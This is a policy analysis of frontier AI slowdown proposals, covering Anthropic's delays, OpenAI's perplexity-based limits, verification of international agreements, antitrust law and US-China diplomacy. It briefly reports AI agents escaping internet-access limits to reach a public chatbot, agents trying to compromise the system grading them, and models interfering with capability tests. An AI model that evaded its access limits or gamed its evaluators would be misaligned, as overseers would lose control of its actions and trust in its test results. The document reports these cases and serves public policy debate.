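On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described further steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for anyone else. It had postponed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

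Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research on making later models more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

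Amodei wants Congress to require a longer waiting period for every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Such a law would turn Anthropic's voluntary act into a shared commitment, measured in days of waiting and enforced by an outside body. He also proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and capability thresholds that a company could pass only with better safeguards. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

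These measures would buy very different amounts of time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for each new model, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
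| Legal wait of 60–90 days from January 2027, for every improvement in models | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because it happens once and the company's other research continues, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, so their order is more believable than the exact figures. Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low.

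Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Waiting that long can be a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic even if Lifland is right about the gain in safety. A company with a two-month lead loses most of it by waiting six weeks, but if its rivals carry on, somebody will still build the next dangerous model at about the same time.

### Whether anyone outside can see the delay, or has matched it

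Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders can't tell whether a delay took place. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough to start. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work that makes models more capable. An evaluator could judge that distinction, but Tech Trenches found no statement that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

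Some outside evidence for the delay comes from the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before listing its shares on 19 November. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company disclosed that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing date also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before announcing it as an example for others.

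The timing gives reason to suspect Anthropic's motives. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing, and the delay affects a future product, not the ones it was already selling.

No rival is known to have matched it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's. The essay announced no new delay but pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

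Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* attributes that pause to a series of security failures, in one of which an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. The pause can't have been a response to Anthropic's announcement. Webtekno says it was unclear whether the pause had ended. Two leading companies slowed part of their work in the same autumn, each for its own reasons and neither on condition that the other did. OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

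It is too early to call the lack of a response a failure, and a rival could have postponed a training run without telling anyone. But Anthropic gave its rivals little reason to follow. It will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its own work, whether or not they wait, so a rival loses nothing by refusing to slow down.

Amodei hopes that rivals will follow for other reasons. In what he calls a "race to the top", companies copy one another's good practices because job candidates and customers reward them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This seems plausible for evaluators or published risk reports, but less so for delays, since a rival that copies a delay loses some of its market position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier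 Essay*, also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, and so encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

OpenAI favors shared limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Its essay of 30 November, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits that could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

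In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. On 22 November, he suggested a unit for those bars in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, known as a token, which is usually a word or part of one. The better it predicts, the lower its perplexity. Pachocki reports the logarithm of this number. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a value of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives these values from his post, to which the last column adds the probability:

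| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to not crossing "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

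The case for this limit resembles the case for a common carbon price. Every company would accept the same number, so nobody would have to compare one company's promise to delay a model with another's promise to hire more safety staff. The limit would also affect the leading company first and give the others time to catch up, so it is notable that OpenAI proposed it. But OpenAI's rivals haven't published comparable figures, so we can't tell which company the limit would stop first.

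Mint's *Explained* lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged with using perplexity as a measure. Companies test their models on different texts. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and near that floor, small improvements would mean large gains in ability. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

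The last of these is the most serious problem for a limit. A company could stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 and keep making its model more capable through better reasoning, much as a government could charge the agreed carbon price while subsidizing its coal mines. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for closing this gap, but the companies would then have to agree on several numbers instead of one.

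Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out another problem. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 90. If one model divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 135, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.67, and only the second crosses a limit of 0.70. The companies could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of characters. They would still need a common text that none of them had used in training, and OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code.

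Even so, capping perplexity may be better than limiting the computing power that companies use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on perplexity would catch at least some of those gains, which a cap on computing power would miss.

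Most of the commitment's other terms are missing. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone, how it would be measured, or who would verify it. The essay of 30 November added that the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor a model, but it didn't specify a number, a date, or who would judge. No other developer is known to have accepted a limit, and OpenAI didn't offer to stop at one alone while the others decide.

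It did make one statement that sounds unconditional, that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make this commitment. But without a test for when control has been surrendered, a company could build anything and still consider the commitment kept.

### Who would gain from the rules

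Anthropic has been accused of seeking rules that protect its own position since well before it delayed a model. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning the company was using fear to get regulation that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the dangers. They may well, but a company that believes in the dangers can still propose rules that hurt its competitors.

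After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules designed for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei's plan for controlling AI included no plan for controlling the officials who could switch it off. Tech Trenches also argues that the rules favor established companies, because a newly listed company can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a wait of up to 90 days, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money.

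The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. A waiting period would also keep the leader from using its best model to build the next one for two or three months, during which companies further behind could catch up. The objection is strongest for a challenger that has just come close enough to the frontier to fall under the law but doesn't yet have the revenue to pay for compliance.

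Anthropic's private lobbying gives critics a better argument. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic did change its position after the full text leaked. Two days later, a policy lead said the company would update the part about state rules, and in his November essay Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed.

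Amodei concedes part of the case against voluntary steps. Tech Trenches quotes him warning that nobody should treat self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". He was arguing for legislation, but the warning applies equally to Anthropic's 14 days.

Lifland objects that the companies are asking for too little. He doubts that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks "very small", as Amodei hopes, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

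A first move that ends if nobody matches it, like the Soviet pause in nuclear testing in 1985, would require much more of AI companies than any of them has offered. It would also depend on a response from a government that none of their offers can bind.

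## Whether conditional limits on AI could be made credible

If the leading AI developers or governments each promised to hold back for as long as the others did, each would still have to decide repeatedly whether to keep its promise. A party has reason to keep the limit if it would gain less by cheating until the others caught it than from continued mutual restraint.

### How long cheating pays

Suppose two developers agree to stop work on more capable models. In this invented example, continued restraint is worth $30 billion to each, mostly because it lowers the risk of a disaster. A developer that secretly keeps working gains a month's lead, worth $5 billion, for every month it works. When the other finds out, it resumes work and the agreement ends.

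Suppose a month's lead is worth $5 billion to A, and cheating would lose it $30 billion. A keeps its word if detection takes four months, because cheating would gain it only $20 billion, but cheats if detection takes eight months, because the gain rises to $40 billion. The break-even point is six months, or three if a month's lead is worth $10 billion.

It also matters who was ahead at the start. Suppose a lead of eight months is decisive, because the leader's AI could then improve itself faster than anyone could catch up, and that reaching it is worth another $100 billion. The table shows what A would gain by cheating, in billions of dollars:

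| Time until detection | A and B start level | A starts 3 months ahead | A starts 5 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 months | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 8 months | 140 | 140 | 140 |

A cheats wherever the figure is above 30. Inspections that take four months would therefore restrain two equal developers, but not one that is already five months ahead. The delay also includes the time B takes to respond, so if B needs two months to restart its training, inspectors have to catch A two months sooner.

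In practice, detection is a matter of chance. A check with a 10% chance of catching A each month would take ten months on average, leaving A with an expected gain of $50 billion from its lead. Three independent checks of this kind would take less than four months on average and cut that gain to about $18 billion. But A would still have a 39% chance of escaping all three for three months. If A started five months ahead, those three months would be enough to reach the decisive lead, and a 39% chance of $100 billion is worth $39 billion, more than the $30 billion it would lose.

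### Counting chips

Inspectors could begin with the hardware, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies in key parts of this supply chain register their factories with a central verifier. The verifier could then compare the number of chips made with the number it finds in data centres.

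The count of AI chips would have to be very accurate. If factories have shipped a million chips and inspectors find 960,000, the missing 40,000 could still train a large model. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would complete about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although the largest developers probably now exceed that threshold.

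No international registry of chips exists. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but it can't always tell where they end up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A registry that started today would also have to trace the chips already sold.

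### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would prohibit large-scale training, provides for continuous checks inside declared data centres, including in-person inspections. Cameras could show whether anyone had removed, added or altered chips.

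The draft also suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly share results, whereas answering customers' questions requires much less traffic between machines. Slower links would therefore hamper training but have little effect on most ordinary use. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which closely resemble ordinary use.

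Developers could also report what their chips did, and inspectors could rerun random parts of the work to see whether the results match. If 5% of the reported segments were false, ten random checks would find at least one 40% of the time, and 50 checks would do so 92% of the time. Honest reports might sometimes fail these checks, because identical runs on AI chips can give slightly different numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes reruns among its six layers of verification, along with taps on network traffic and sensors that estimate how much computing the chips have done. The sensors could show that supposedly idle chips were busy.

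No treaty gives foreign inspectors access to AI data centres, and much of this equipment is still at the research stage. The closest precedent is nuclear inspection. According to the draft treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators can learn things that chip counts can't show, such as a more efficient training method or heavier use of AI in a company's own research. METR's work inside Anthropic is an early example. But companies grant this access voluntarily and can restrict it. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who called such audits a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until companies settle and publish their commitments. No Chinese developer is known to have admitted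 foreign evaluators.

Whistleblowers can reveal secret projects at sites inspectors don't know about. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His evidence was decisive, but it came some 15 years after the programme began to expand.

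A large project is harder to keep secret. If each team member has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given month, a secret team of 200 has a 63% chance of exposure that month, and a team of 20 has about a 10% chance. If AI did more of the research, companies could use smaller teams, leaving fewer potential witnesses. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks at large Californian developers, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners could go to prison.

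### What to limit

Amodei's September essay named three things that companies could limit together, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, explains. These were the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. His later essay added a waiting period, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity. The main candidates differ in who can check them and how a developer could get round them:

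| Unit | Who could check it | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inspectors who count chips and hours of use | Better algorithms, or smaller runs that copy a stronger model's answers |
| Waiting period between models | Evaluators who know when training ended | Keeping a finished model secret, or making gradual updates that never count as a new model |
| Capability threshold | Testers with full access to the model | Tests that fail to bring out what the model can do |

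A fixed compute limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued for two years, a developer could reach the performance the limit originally allowed with an eighth of the computing, and a count of its chips would still show compliance. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, so someone would have to measure the improvement.

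A waiting period between models has more effect as development speeds up. Suppose nobody can begin the next model until 90 days after finishing the last. If a model takes 270 days to develop, the wait reduces the number of models each year by a quarter. If AI shortens development to 90 days, the same wait cuts the number in half.

Capability thresholds cover improvements from any source, including better algorithms. For example, if a model can break into software at a certain success rate, its developer might have to prove that it has stronger safeguards before continuing. But the tests take place after the model exists, and the model may interfere with them. In the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight.

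Limits on compute seem the best starting point for an agreement between governments, since inspectors can check much of the compute without reading a rival's code. Capability thresholds are more practical within one country, where a regulator can demand access to the models.

### Who would have to join

An agreement among American companies to slow down could hold for a while if they are well ahead. If Chinese developers were nine months behind and the Americans halved their speed, the gap would close by half a month every month and disappear after 18 months. The American companies could agree to slow down immediately for a year and to continue after that only if China joined. If the gap were only two months, Chinese developers would catch up in four months.

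The smaller gap may be closer to the truth. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months covers the whole Chinese field, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had reached frontier-level performance. Kimi K3 is also open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

A violation can't be reversed once the model's weights are published. If A breaks the agreement by training a secret model, B can demand that A stop using it. But if A has published the weights, thousands of people have copies, and stopping A no longer helps. The parties would therefore need to check open-weight models before release, even if the agreement set the same training rules for all models.

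OpenAI opposes singling out open models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), it argued that most of them compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and that safety rules should cover only the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. A rule that covers every developer planning to exceed the limit, however it releases its models, is compatible with both aims. It would also apply to a close follower as soon as it caught up, without anyone having to revise a list of names.

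Several companies could hold out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to the September call for a slowdown without endorsing it. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. A national law could bind Meta anyway. No one can bind the United States or China that way, so an agreement should probably name both as essential members. Either can already wreck the agreement by refusing to join, so naming them gives them little extra power. Naming many more states would repeat the mistake of the nuclear test ban. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would also matter to any limit on chips, though none of them has a leading AI developer.

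Access to chips could work like the Montreal Protocol's trade rule, with members keeping access and outsiders losing it. But this gives China a reason to join only if it would get the chips by doing so. In November the US government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If the restrictions apply whatever China does about safety, they may slow its developers, but they give its government no incentive to accept a limit.

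### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, and a conditional commitment that others accept looks very much like an agreement. A company that slows down on its own faces little risk under that law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could see a slowdown as a restriction on output. If its sole purpose is to restrict production, it is illegal however good the motive. Otherwise the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A conditional limit requires companies to promise to slow down together, which the firm thinks would look very different from a promise to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable.

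Courts might give safety little weight even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society had defended as protecting public safety. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition specialists, argued that this ruling may prevent courts from balancing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit.

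Other lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so favour competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have created their own problem by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and let slower releases follow.

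AI companies that agree on a safety standard could end up treating it as the most that any of them has to do. Something similar happened when several carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes. They agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed on 12 September to slow down, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They may struggle to show what the companies agreed to do, since none of the companies named a limit. A well-drafted conditional commitment would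 specify the act and its trigger, which would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

### What OpenAI asked and what a statute could do

OpenAI reportedly asked members of Congress how far competition law would allow an industry-wide slowdown (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*). It has said publicly that it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). These positions are consistent if the talks cover safety methods but not the pace of development. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

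Regulators were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for regulation along with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with concerns and was considering new guidance. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that a likely model for it, the 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

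Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would reassure the companies somewhat, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing them.

The bill closest to passing, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data, but it would not permit a slowdown either. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the proposal went into the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by early November, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law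 Extension*).

Congress could go further by exempting a specific agreement, perhaps one that an agency approves and reviews every year. Critics of this option include Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

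Alternatively, Congress could impose the limit itself. Companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with their rivals, which removes most of the legal risk and also binds those that would have refused. Such a law could contain its own condition on foreign action:

> No developer may begin a training run above the limit while this section is in force. The section takes effect 30 days after the Secretary of Commerce certifies that China applies an equivalent limit, and lapses 60 days after the Secretary withdraws the certification.

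This wording would let Congress commit the United States before China acted, while protecting American companies if China refused. The Secretary would still decide whether the condition had been met, so China would have to trust an American official's assessment. An international inspectorate could supply the evidence for that assessment.

The midterm elections may make it easier to pass legislation. Democrats will control both chambers from January, although Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans for AI are still unclear. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, too few to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

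### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump has little interest in a limit. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. A government that dismisses that danger puts less value on mutual restraint. In the example of A and B, if restraint were worth $5 billion instead of $30 billion, inspectors would have to catch a cheat within one month instead of six.

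In September 2026, he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

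The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit there that AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative aspects that needed great care. He also said that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech the same day. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

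None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, but it could help prepare for a limit. Two governments that use the same tests have a common measure of capability, and the warning channel would let them raise a suspected breach before either abandoned an agreement.

China's willingness to accept a limit is also uncertain, since Xi's general support for human control commits him to very little. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese state media criticised Amodei's plan as a response to Chinese competition. China Daily described it as a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei said he wanted to preserve the American lead.

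Whether the countries limit speed or capability affects this dispute. If both agree to halve their speed, the country that is nine months behind stays behind and takes twice as long to reach each new level. If both agree to stop at the same level of capability, the country that is behind can catch up before it has to stop. China should therefore prefer a common ceiling, and the United States a common speed limit. A compromise might set a ceiling slightly above the best American models and raise it at agreed intervals.

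### Treaties with a trigger

Governments could also agree now on a limit that starts only when AI becomes more dangerous. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed such a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2025. Developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute would face close oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes would audit them. The institutes could halt development if they found the risks unacceptable.

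This is easier to sign than an immediate pause, because governments that doubt the danger can expect the trigger never to occur. But a model capable enough to set off the trigger is also likely to make a lead more valuable. If a month's lead rises in value from $5 billion to $10 billion when the trigger occurs, inspectors have to catch cheating within three months instead of six. Governments would therefore need to have inspections working beforehand, which would mean paying for them and accepting the intrusion while the danger still seemed distant.

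Amodei suggests a series of increasingly difficult agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times. The easiest would ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. The next would require shared testing before release, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a slowdown or pause in all frontier development. Even the modest early agreements would give inspectors some practice. But governments mostly don't want biological weapons, so keeping that ban would be weak evidence that they would keep a limit on something they do want.

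In November 2023, Britain brought together the American and Chinese governments, and both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration recognised that these risks were international and called for cooperation, but it set no limits on AI and no conditions that would trigger them.

### What carries over from climate and ozone

An AI limit has some practical advantages over a climate treaty. Emissions come from billions of engines, boilers and farms, while a handful of companies in two countries train most of the leading models. These companies depend on chips from very few factories and on data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The Montreal Protocol also dealt with a small group of chemical producers, which made monitoring and trade restrictions easier.

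Ozone and climate treaties can tolerate slow detection, but limits on AI might not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that countries had agreed to stop making, had been rising since about 2013. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities took action. The treaty survived about five years of cheating because the cheats had gained only a modest amount of money and the ozone layer could still recover. If a developer secretly trained AI for five years, there might be nobody left who could respond.

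Treaty-making is also slow compared with AI development. The Paris Agreement took almost eleven months to enter into force, which was fast for a climate treaty. By Amodei's figures, Chinese developers could match today's best American models in that time. Governments would therefore probably need to apply a limit provisionally from the day they signed it.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that a slowdown is possible in theory but calls the coordination it needs "highly unrealistic" at present. The sceptics' best argument is that, besides the political obstacles, a decisive lead could be worth more than any penalty. If AI can improve itself very quickly, a few months of secret work could be enough to gain that lead. A limit would be easier to keep if AI can't improve that quickly, but it would also be less necessary.

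Supporters can answer that rapid self-improvement would still need many chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding. They can also point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles because each could count the other's launchers from space. Amodei thinks slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up little strategic advantage. The comparison with missiles is imperfect, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a better algorithm. But missile limits didn't need perfect inspection, because hiding a few extra missiles would not have let either side escape retaliation.

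A decisive lead is also worth less if the winner can't control what it builds. Suppose that a secret sprint to the decisive lead has a 70% chance of earning A $100 billion and a 30% chance of causing an accident that costs it $300 billion. On average, A loses $20 billion on the sprint, before counting the $30 billion it would have gained from restraint. A government that believed such figures would have its own reason to keep the limit, and its rivals would have less need to detect a violation within weeks. At present the American president accepts that AI has some negative aspects but publicly dismisses the idea that it could take over the world or destroy humanity.
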